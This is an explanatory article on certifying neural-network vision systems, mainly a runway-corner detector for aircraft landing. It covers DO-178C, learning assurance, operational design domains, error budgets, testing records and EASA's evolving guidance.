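# Certifying AI vision systems through testing during development: what can and cannot be verified

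## Certification, testing and trained vision systems

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Airliners must be certified before they carry passengers, and medical devices and road vehicles have their own approval processes. Some products now submitted for approval contain a vision system, which pairs a camera with a neural network that identifies runways, pedestrians or signs of eye disease. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are learned from example data rather than set by a programmer. This is a difficulty for regulators because their methods for software assume that an engineer specified each part and can explain why it is there.

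The developer is the organisation that builds the system and seeks approval. The assessor judges the evidence and may be a public authority, an accredited body or, under self-assessment, the developer itself. Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking the system against the requirements, and certification is the formal statement that may follow.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes all safety certification as the scrutiny of an argument in which evidence must justify claims about safety. Some of the evidence concerns the product, such as test results, and some concerns the process that made it, such as the developers' qualifications and the coding rules they followed. The resulting certificate or approval may cover a product, a process or an organisation. An aircraft's type certificate covers a product and means the manufacturer has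 shown that the design complies with the regulations. Approval of a process means that a way of working meets a standard, and approval of an organisation means that a company has the staff, procedures and controls to do such work. A company with a quality certificate can still ship a detector that performs poorly. Authorities approve aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

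A runway detector uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway during approach. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues built the network for one such detector at Stanford and describe it in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The network takes a single image and returns the positions of the runway's four corners in that image. Because the runway's real dimensions are known, other software can use geometry to calculate the position of the camera, and hence of the aircraft. The images are typically taken several kilometres away, where the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

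Suppose the developer requires the detector to locate every corner to within two pixels. Verification checks whether the detector meets that requirement. Validation checks whether the requirement is the right one, including whether two pixels is tight enough and whether the requirement should be about corners at all. A detector can pass every verification test and still be unsafe if the specified tolerance is too loose.

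### Severity and the one-in-a-billion figure

How much evidence an aircraft system needs depends on what happens when it fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes and assigns each a tolerable probability. Software then receives an assurance level, from A to E, according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have. The last column gives Rushby's count of the objectives a developer had to satisfy at each level under the 1992 edition of the software standard.

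| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
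| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | None |

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA traces it to British rules of the Concorde era. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so it allowed one per ten million hours for all system-related catastrophes together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

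A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers calculate the figure from component failure rates and the way backups combine rather than demonstrating it by flying. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

This calculation suits software poorly because software fails when an input exposes a design error, not because it wears out. In simple equipment, engineers could find such errors by testing everything. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical because it would require too many tests. The developer may instead use development assurance, a disciplined process for preventing errors and catching those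 that occur. The more severe the effects of a failure, the stricter this process must be.

### How conventional aircraft software earns approval

For software, that discipline is DO-178C, a standard dated December 2011 from the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. It is not law, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) both recognise it as one acceptable means of showing compliance. A developer may propose another, but must persuade the authority that it is as good.

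A high-level requirement might be, roughly, that a voice calls out "five hundred" as the aircraft descends through 500 feet. Low-level requirements break this down into what a programmer needs to know, such as how often to read the altimeter, how to tell a descent from a climb, and what to do with an invalid reading. The programmer writes source code from these requirements, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft's computer.

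Traceability means that the developer records links in both directions at each step, as Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics*. Every requirement must lead to some code, and every line of code must trace back to a requirement or be left out of the aircraft.

Testers derive the tests from the requirements, not the code. They feed in a series of falling altitudes, check that the call comes once and at the right moment, then try abnormal inputs. Structural coverage analysis then measures which parts of the code those tests ran. A part that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or "dead" code that no input can reach. Level A requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome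 by itself. The decision "below 500 feet and descending" takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. Rushby finds three purposes in this objective: making testing thorough, forcing the requirements to be as detailed as the code, and exposing unreachable code.

Rushby reconstructed those purposes because the standard mostly does not give its reasons. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out to write down the argument implicit in DO-178C. In many places they found no explanation of why meeting a given group of objectives should be enough. These gaps did little harm while aircraft software stayed much the same from one generation to the next. They become a problem when someone wants to replace an objective, because nobody can be sure what other purposes the old one served.

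Verification under DO-178C includes reviews and analyses as well as testing. Valentin and colleagues cite the standard's statement that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. In conventional software, much of the confidence placed in a test comes from reading the code. For the altitude call, a test at 499 feet establishes only what happens at 499 feet. The engineer believes the result also holds at 498 because a reviewer has read the code and found nothing in it that treats 498 differently.

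Failure conditions are assigned tolerable rates, but the objectives concern correctness, and higher levels have more of them. Rushby calls it a conundrum why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. The explanation Rushby favors is that an assessor of critical software is judging how likely it is to contain no faults. Software without faults never fails, and each further check makes the absence of faults more probable. Even if this explanation holds for ordinary code, it is hard to see how it could apply to a vision network, which already has a measured error rate above zero.

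The approach has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, though he gave some of the credit to the industry's caution and safety culture. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 complicate that record. In both, the flight-control software received false sensor data and largely did what its requirements prescribed, so the crashes were failures of validation more than of verification.

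### Training a vision network and freezing it

Training starts from labelled images, here pictures of runway approaches with the runway's four corners marked. The network computes corner positions for a batch of images, and a formula measures how far off they are. The training program then uses calculus to find which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, makes small changes in those directions, and repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times. No one writes down what a runway looks like. The Stanford group began with DINOv2-S, a general-purpose vision network with roughly 21 million parameters, added about 1,500 more to produce corner positions, and trained the combined network on images from two flight simulators and two satellite sources.

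The developer also chooses the layout of the network, the size of the steps and the length of training, mostly by trial. The developer trains several candidates and compares them on a separate set of images, called the validation set. (In machine learning, this use of "validation" doesn't refer to checking requirements.) The winning candidate's score on that set tends to be too high, because it won partly by luck. Even if twenty candidates were equally good, some would score higher than others by chance. The developer therefore keeps a third set of images, the held-out test set, out of both training and selection, and uses it to estimate the performance reported to the assessor.

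Keeping the test set separate from the training data takes some care. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, engineers at the aviation company Xwing, prefer that an independent party collect the test set. At the least, they want its images to come from different flights than the training images. Successive frames of one approach are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set.

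After training, the developer freezes the parameters, and the assessor evaluates the frozen network. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed at approval, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and its first approvals will cover only learned systems. EASA also limits itself for now to networks trained in advance on labelled data. Both agencies set these limits because a network that changes after approval is no longer the one that was tested.

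A frozen network gives the same corners every time it is run on the same image, provided the code that runs it is deterministic. Gariel and colleagues list five things that determine a network's output: the training code, the starting parameters, the training data, the code that runs the network and the input image. After freezing, only the image varies. People often suppose that a frozen network still behaves somewhat randomly, probably because the starting values and the order of the images in training are often random, and because performance is usually reported in percentages. But a detector that is right on 98% of test images will fail on the same 2% each time the test is repeated, and chance affects only which images it receives in use.

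A trained vision system's output can be repeatable without being predictable. Gariel and colleagues warn that a network's output can change suddenly between two nearly identical images, and they require the developer to test for stability. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, therefore go too far when they call the outputs of such systems "neither random nor unpredictable" and write that similar inputs will get consistent responses.

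### Why the trace from requirement to code breaks

The same kind of trace is difficult to draw for the runway detector. The high-level requirement can be written much as before, together with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. The code is short and generic. It multiplies, adds and passes the result to the next layer, and much the same lines would run a network that detects pedestrians. Whatever is specific to runways is in the parameters, which number from millions to billions in vision networks, and no one can identify the ones that find the far left corner in haze. Boniol and colleagues, at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, describe a network that detects both the landing track and other aircraft, where it is difficult to determine which part of the network does which job.

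Tracing parameters back up to requirements also fails, because nobody can name the requirement that a given parameter serves or say whether the aircraft would be safer without it. Structural coverage also fails, because a single image can exercise the entire network. Training images have replaced the low-level requirements in the middle of the traceability chain, and nobody has written down the requirements those images represent.

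Without a trace from requirements to code, an engineer cannot read a network to justify extending a test result to inputs nobody has tried. Valentin and colleagues observe that assurance of a network in practice often rests only on its score on held-out data. They argue that this cannot be enough, because a network can score well by relying on some accident of the images instead of the geometry of runways. The missing trace probably matters least at Level D, where, according to Holloway and Graydon, DO-178C requires the executable code to be checked directly against the high-level requirements. From Level C upward, the standard relies on low-level requirements, which a network lacks.

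Regulators and industry are developing a substitute called learning assurance, a set of planned actions that give confidence in the learning process when nobody can inspect its result line by line. The aviation standard for it was still unfinished in mid-2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324, on the certification of aeronautical products that use AI, as under development. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first edition to cover only Levels C and D, and reported no agreement on guidance for Levels A or B. A runway detector would belong in Level A or B if its errors could make an aircraft touch down beside the runway and nothing else on board would catch them.

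## Stating what the vision system must do, and where

A certificate can only be as precise as the requirement behind it. If the runway detector were only required to "find the runway", an assessor could confirm that it found runways in the test images, but nobody would know whether an error of ten pixels counted as a failure or whether the detector was supposed to work in haze. Learning assurance therefore starts, like conventional software development, with a written statement of what the system must do. This statement is harder to write for a vision system, and the developer must also state the conditions in which it applies.

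Security certification has run into the same difficulty. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, accredited laboratories evaluate the security of products such as routers and firewalls. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, reviews how these evaluations go wrong, drawing partly on experience as an evaluator. Each certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, examined against a written list of claims. This list makes testing possible. If a vendor claims that a device supports twelve named encryption methods, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work. A trained classifier has no such list because its behaviour is a learned function, and Patel finds it unclear what to require of a classifier or how a laboratory would test such a requirement. Patel mostly evaluated cryptography, and bases the remarks on machine learning on the structure of the standard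 rather than on attempts to evaluate a classifier. Still, the argument seems right, and it is not specific to security.

### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a complete requirement

If a car must "detect every pedestrian", its developer has to decide whether that includes a person in a wheelchair, a child whose head shows above a parked car, a figure on a poster, or someone so far away that they cover four pixels. The developer can settle each of these cases, but new ones will keep arising. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which studies an automated braking system, notes that differences in pedestrians' size and clothing, or in light and weather, can make the system fail its safety requirement. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that developers use machine learning for such tasks because they cannot specify them clearly. If an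 engineer could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, they could program that definition directly instead of training a model.

In practice, labelled images take the place of the missing definition. Whoever labels them decides the hard cases, often without recording why, and those decisions become the specification. This is less of a problem for the runway detector, because a runway's corners are physical points with measurable coordinates, so every image has a right answer.

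Developers can still write useful requirements without a complete definition. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends stating the required performance and the explicit conditions in which it must hold. Another approach starts from the controller that uses the network's output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that common detectors come with no specification of their errors, and uses "perception contracts", which bound those errors. An engineer can then check whether a controller that is safe with perfect perception stays safe with errors of that size. This check is possible only during development, when the true position is known.

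### An operational design domain for the runway detector

The idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, comes from road vehicles. EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) adapts it to aviation by splitting it in two. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, such as altitude, distance and weather. The operational design domain refines these conditions for the learned component and adds properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast.

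Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, tried to write such a domain for vision-based landing. They found that the list of relevant conditions "could be infinite". They first described the images as every image a camera might capture during landings at a very large set of airports, a description they called unexploitable. They could, however, define the geometry, using the distance to the runway, two angles for the aircraft's position and three for its orientation.

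*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised those ranges for a public collection of about 110,000 synthetic approach images. The runway detector's domain below uses the paper's geometry. The paper assumes optimal weather without quantifying it, so the domain's visibility and light figures are illustrative.

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance before the runway threshold | 280 to 6,000 m |
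| Sideways angle from the runway centreline | Up to 3° on either side |
| Vertical approach angle | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 15° down to 5° up |
| Roll (bank) | Up to 30° beyond 4,500 m, 15° down to 2,500 m, 10° closer in |
| Yaw (heading relative to the runway) | Up to 24° beyond 2,500 m, 18.5° closer in |
| Visibility | At least 8 km, with no rain, falling snow or fog |
| Light | Sun at least 10° above the horizon |
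| Runway type | Paved, with standard threshold stripes |
| View | Whole runway in the image, with nothing hiding it |

The distance limits matter because a pixel covers more ground the farther away the runway is. In a sample scenario from Bougacha and colleagues, images are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view. At 6,000 metres, a runway 45 metres wide covers about seven pixels, so an error of two pixels is roughly 13 metres sideways. At 280 metres, the same error is about 60 centimetres. Errors along the flight path can be larger. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates bounds on position error when each of the four corners carries one pixel of noise and the software must estimate both the aircraft's position and its attitude. At 2 kilometres, the bound along the flight path exceeds 700 metres, while the sideways and vertical bounds are between 24 and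 52 metres. A two-pixel tolerance is therefore too loose if the landing system requires distance from the runway at that range.

A range is only useful if someone can check whether images fall within it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) adopted a compact domain for runway detection, with clauses on markings, a single runway, an unobstructed view and clear daylight. Of the 12,212 training images in the earlier LARD collection, they found that only 7,868 (about 64%) were inside this domain, and they discarded the rest. They could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the image records contained nothing about weather or lighting.

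The specification also needs a rule for runways just outside the domain. Bougacha and colleagues labelled these as a separate "extended" band and trained two detectors, one on runways inside the domain and the other on both groups. They scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. When only runways inside the domain counted as correct, the first detector scored higher, 0.70 to 0.63, because the second also detected runways in the band and each one counted as a false alarm. When the same detectors were scored with runways in the band also counted as correct, the second scored higher, 0.69 to 0.65. Which one is better depends on whether the developer considers it an error to detect a runway when the aircraft is 3.5° off the centreline.

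### Snow, a closed runway and a parallel runway

On a sunny morning after heavy snow, visibility is excellent and the sun is high enough, but snow covers the runway's standard threshold stripes. It is unclear whether the domain, as written, includes this approach. "With standard threshold stripes" could mean that the airport painted them or that the camera can see them, and it isn't obvious that snow on a runway counts as something hiding it. The safer wording is "with threshold stripes visible in the image", but then the aircraft would need to recognise the stripes to know whether it can trust the component that recognises the runway. A pilot could instead rely on the airport's report of surface conditions. The developer would then have to write down that reliance as an assumption, because the detector's safety would depend on the report being current.

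A closed runway can satisfy every row of the table. If the airport closed it an hour ago, it may look the same as it did yesterday, and a detector that returns its four corners meets the requirement. Landing there would still be dangerous, but no test against the corner requirement would reveal the problem, because it is a failure of validation. Closed runways have to be ruled out elsewhere in the system. In EASA's example landing system, the pilot chooses the runway or the system takes it from the flight plan, so the check belongs at that step. Airports can also mark a closed runway with large crosses. If the developer wants the network to recognise them, that is a further requirement, with its own images and tests.

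Cappi and colleagues judged that a plain object detector could hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft was meant to land on, so they limited the domain to cases in which the aircraft is within the approach cone of only one runway. The distance and angle limits define this cone. Other runways may be visible. This restriction makes the task easier but excludes a lot of flying, since airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. With the table's limit of 3°, the cone extends about 310 metres to each side at a distance of 6,000 metres, so the cones of two side-by-side runways overlap there if the runways are less than about 630 metres apart.

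Bougacha and colleagues accept the overlap and label every runway whose cone contains the aircraft. The detector must then find all of these runways, and another component must choose among them. That seems the better division of work for an airliner, but lining up with the wrong runway is a dangerous error, and the requirement to prevent it must now be written for that other component instead of the network.

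### Human perception as the standard

Geometry can be specified in degrees and metres, but it is much less clear how much blur or frost a detector should tolerate. Hu and colleagues propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

The researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, and scored each change from 0 (no visible harm) to 1 by how much it degraded the visible information. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". For each kind of change, the researchers found the score at which people's accuracy fell significantly. For frost it was 0.84, so a program can test whether the network meets the requirement that its accuracy not drop under frost up to that score. A program can test a second requirement without correct labels,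 by comparing the network's answers before and after the change.

None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some of the failures were minor. ResNet-50, a widely used network, was right on 99.5% of the original images and 99.1% of the noisy ones. The rule for passing was also very strict. A network's accuracy had to be no worse on the altered images, with a margin for sampling error, so a network that did equally well on both sets would almost always fail. Other failures were more serious. One network's accuracy fell from 99% to 91% when the contrast changed, and the human thresholds are a reason to call that a defect, because people coped with the same changes.

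Human perception may not be the right standard. *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently (2022)* gives one reason in its title: if people and networks fail on different images, a limit based on human failures may be in the wrong place for a network. The thresholds also depend on the images. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when Hu and colleagues used a collection of much smaller pictures, so the runway developer would need a new experiment with approach images. Participants also only had to say whether a car was present. The landing calculation needs the positions of the runway's corners, and a pilot may recognise a runway through haze without being able to place its corners to within two pixels.

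The requirement also doesn't constrain the network beyond the human limit. In fog too thick for people to see through, a network could report a runway that isn't there without breaching the requirement. Hu and colleagues describe human performance as a minimum, which is reasonable for recognition tasks that people already perform and gives the developer a defensible number instead of a guess. For the runway detector, though, the tolerance on the corners has to come from what the aircraft needs to land safely.

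### From a system target to 1 in 1,000

The permitted rate of errors also has to come from the aircraft. Suppose that the safety assessment allows 1 dangerous undetected error in 100,000 approaches. "Dangerous" here means that the calculated position is wrong by enough, for long enough, to put the landing at risk. Suppose also that an independent check, such as a comparison with satellite navigation, catches 99% of the network's dangerous errors. An error gets through only if the network makes it and the check misses it:

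rate of undetected errors = rate of network errors × share the check misses

The check misses 1 in 100. The network may therefore err dangerously in 1 approach in 1,000, because 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

If the check catches only 90% of errors instead of 99%, the network's allowed error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The 99% must also hold for the errors this network makes, in the conditions where it makes them, and that depends on whether the check is really independent. Even with a good check, supporting a figure of 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of test approaches.

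Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a fuller example. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect "no entry" signs and warn pilots who are taxiing towards them. Failing to warn the pilots counts as a minor failure, which is tolerable up to once per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides that allowance among the system's parts, assumes two signs per flight, and arrives at a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations for the network and its supporting software.

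### Why accuracy per image is not safety per approach

Developers usually measure a vision network's errors per image, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 is per approach. They can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how the errors are spread.

Suppose the runway detector processes ten images a second while the aircraft covers the distance from 6,000 to 280 metres at 70 metres a second, which gives about 800 images per approach. If 99% of images are processed correctly, an average approach contains eight bad images, however the errors are distributed. If the errors are scattered, software that compares successive positions can discard them, and perhaps no approach is dangerous. If they all fall in the same few approaches, for instance those to one airport with unusual markings, 1 approach in 100 is wrong from beginning to end, which is ten times the limit.

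Pai's warning system shows how a developer can connect the two measures. The software examines a window of 12 images and confirms a sign if the network found it in at least 6, so it fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each miss is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

Here p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are misses. The limit of 2 in 10,000 allows p to be about 0.124, and Pai rounds this down to a requirement of at most 0.1. At that value the formula gives about 1 failure in 20,000, so a network that misses the sign in one image in ten appears more than good enough.

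The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Successive frames are very alike, so a network that misses a faded sign in one will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. With p still at 0.1, the system then fails to warn of 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the frames are not independent, but argues that the formula can still set the requirement, though not verify it. This argument is only partly convincing. Pai also writes that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction", but for the figure per image that is true only if the misses are independent. The separate limit per taxi operation is what protects the aircraft. Pai keeps this limit among the requirements, and the developer must verify it on real sequences of images. The figure per image is better understood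 as a design target for the people training the network.

Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. This omission would be more serious for a runway detector. If the detector finds nothing, the pilot gets no guidance and can fly another approach, but a confident detection in the wrong place can steer the aircraft there. The limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore has to count approaches in which the system reports a dangerously wrong position as valid, rather than missed runways.

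## How tests made during development become certification evidence

Before accepting a high score on held-out images as evidence that the runway detector meets its limit of 1 dangerous error in 1,000 approaches, the assessor needs to know whether the labels were correct, whether anyone used the test images to choose among candidate networks, and whether the network on the aircraft is the one that was tested. The developer has to document all of this during development. Learning assurance consists largely of deciding which records to keep and what each one has to show.

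### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the parts and then of the whole. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company building autonomous flight software, published a report that added a second V, making a W. The second V is there because developers verify a neural network twice, first as trained on the development computers and again after converting it to run on the aircraft. The report's sequel, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes each step.

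The table applies the steps to the runway detector. The errors in the last column are examples.

| Step | Record the assessor receives | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Plan for learning assurance, requirements for the network and its data, ranges of the operational design domain | A tolerance too loose for the landing system |
| Data management | Source of each image, labelling rules, preparation steps, list of images in each set | Frames from one flight in both the training and test sets |
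| Training | Settings, code and data versions, all candidates and the rule for choosing among them | A network that won because someone changed the rule afterwards |
| Verification of the trained network | Test scores and an analysis of the failures | Poor accuracy at long range that the average conceals |
| Conversion to the onboard version | Each change to the network, with the tools and their versions | An undocumented loss of numerical precision |
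| Verification of the onboard version | The same tests on the aircraft's computer, plus timing and memory use | Corners that moved during conversion, or answers that arrive late |
| Integration | Tests of the whole landing system against its requirements | Correct corners combined with the wrong runway's dimensions |

EASA expects developers to repeat parts of this sequence many times. If verification shows that the detector fails in low sun, the team may collect more images, which changes the training and every later result. The process also includes independent data and learning verification, a separate check that the developer used the data correctly throughout and that the data still match the requirements.

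### Requirements, data and training

At the first step, EASA asks for requirements on both the data and the network. The data requirements cover where the images come from, how to label them, their accuracy and resolution, their protection against corruption, and how independent the three sets of images must be. Specialists then review the ranges of the operational design domain.

Later steps produce requirements that nobody foresaw. Suppose the training team cuts the width of each camera image from 1,024 pixels to 512 so that the network runs faster. At 6,000 metres the runway now covers three or four pixels instead of seven. A one-pixel error in the smaller image equals two pixels in the original, which is the whole tolerance. EASA calls such requirements "derived" and asks the developer to pass them back to the people responsible for the safety assessment. This step is easy to forget because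 image size looks like an ordinary setting to the training team.

Labels need written rules too. Without them, one labeller may mark a runway's corner at the edge of the asphalt and another at the edge of the white paint, and the network will learn a mixture of both. Developers often add mirrored copies of images for variety, but mirroring turns a runway's left corners into right ones. Unless the developer also swaps the labels, the copies teach the network the wrong answer. If the developer makes the copies before dividing up the images, a picture can end up in the training set and its mirror image in the test set.

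EASA requires separate training, validation and test sets, but might accept some overlap with the test set when the system is not very critical. The effect of a known overlap is easy to estimate. If a network is right on 95% of new images and on every training image, it will score 95.5% on a test set in which 10% of the images came from training. Near-duplicates, such as successive frames from one landing approach, are a bigger problem because nobody counts them.

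Before training, the developer records the performance measures, the candidate networks, the rule for choosing among them, and the computers and software in use. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer must qualify the training software, which means showing that it is reliable enough to depend on, only if they want credit for the training process itself, and EASA prefers to concentrate on the finished network. That is sensible for faults that lower the test score, but a fault in the training software that affects only rare images could go undetected.

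The developer then evaluates the chosen network on the test set, ideally once. Cima and colleagues correct the 2020 report, whose wording suggested that the test set was part of the cycle of training and selection. They allow a developer to test several networks on it only under careful control, because picking the best score can make a network look more accurate than it is. If twenty networks are each right on 98% of images in the long run and their errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score about 98.8% on a test set of 1,000 images, so its error rate appears to be 1.2% instead of 2%. In practice, networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is smaller. A log of every use of the test set lets the assessor judge how serious the effect is. EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network could do on new images.

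### Converting the network and testing it again

Developers usually train networks on powerful processors and often store each parameter as a 32-bit number. An aircraft's computer has less memory and power, so developers may round the parameters to 8 bits, remove parts of the network or reorganise the calculation. EASA asks developers to document these changes and show that they do not degrade the network's behaviour.

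An 8-bit number has 256 possible values. If the detector returned a corner's horizontal position as an 8-bit number in an image 1,024 pixels wide, it could place the corner only at every fourth pixel. Rounding alone could then cause an error of up to two pixels. A 16-bit output would reduce that error to less than a hundredth of a pixel. The effect of rounding inside the network is harder to predict, because small errors pass through many layers and may cancel out or grow, so the developer has to measure it.

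An equal test score on the aircraft's computer doesn't prove that converting the network to run there changed nothing. Suppose the trained network and the onboard version each get 9,800 of 10,000 images right. The conversion may have corrected 100 old errors and created 100 new ones. If all the new errors come from approaches to one airport, landing there has become more dangerous. Comparing the two versions' outputs image by image would reveal these changes. This comparison needs no labels, so the developer can run it on far more images than the test set contains.

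All of these comparisons depend on having the right files. Configuration control means keeping a numbered version of everything that affects the result, including the images, labels, training code, parameters, conversion tools and test reports. The developer can record a cryptographic hash of the parameter file, a short code that changes if even one parameter does, so that an assessor can confirm that the file on the aircraft is the file the developer tested. The hash can't show that the onboard version came from the trained network, because conversion changes the file. To confirm that, the assessor needs the record of the conversion and preferably the means to repeat it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that if the developer later changes the onboard computer, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over, and the developer must work out which results still hold.

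Integration can expose errors that tests on stored images miss. For example, the detector might take 0.2 seconds to process an image. If the landing system treats the result as current, an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second will be 14 metres past the calculated position, even if the detector located every corner to within a pixel.

### SMIRK, an openly published safety case

Companies rarely publish such records in full, but one open example from road vehicles is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) published its code and its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their paper, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, follows AMLAS, a University of York method that also influenced the draft aviation standard, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

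AMLAS has six stages, which cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The sequence resembles the W-shaped process, but at each stage the developer must also write an argument connecting the evidence to a safety claim. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C often leaves this argument out.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The system is designed only for one pedestrian on a straight rural road in daylight. The team concentrated on the danger of braking unnecessarily, which could cause a rear-end collision, so they added a second network to reject images unlike the training data. A simulator supplied all the images and their labels.

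The detector had to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. It also had to miss the pedestrian no more than once in 99% of sequences of five successive images. A network that misses 7% of images at random would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because it would miss two or more images in about 4% of sequences, and the limit is 1%. The team checks the second requirement on real sequences, so the check doesn't depend on the assumption of independent errors that weakens Pai's per-image figure.

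The team tested the network separately on near and distant pedestrians, on people running, and on men, women and children. They also ran the whole braking system through simulated encounters, some with simple shapes such as cones and spheres in place of people. They concluded that the network was safe within its domain. But the training and test images come from the same simulator and share its artificial light, textures and human figures, so the tests reveal little about how SMIRK would perform on a real road.

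### From the 2020 report to the current drafts

EASA described the 2020 report as a first major step in defining learning assurance. The project behind that report used a visual landing system as its example. A second project, which ended in May 2021, used a system for detecting other aircraft. It worked out the steps that the first project had mostly left aside, especially converting the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA turned the results into guidance for developers in December 2021 and extended it in March 2024.

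The guidance classifies AI systems by their relationship to people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it works with one and may act under supervision, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the assurance levels. A runway detector that only displays guidance to the pilot could be at Level 1 and still be in assurance Level A, if a wrong position could lead a pilot flying in cloud to hit the ground.

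None of this guidance is binding. In November 2025, EASA took a step towards rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers would have to keep data traceable and data sets independent, and that systems could not continue learning in service. EASA would also limit how critical the first AI systems may be. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to each area of aviation, was still to come.

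In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a third version of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. The new version adds Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. These additions matter little for the runway detector, which learns from labelled images before approval.

The joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the SAE International and EUROCAE committee's slides for a meeting with the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gives a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a document on use cases is to follow in mid-2027. EASA had worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support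 the agency's own rules.

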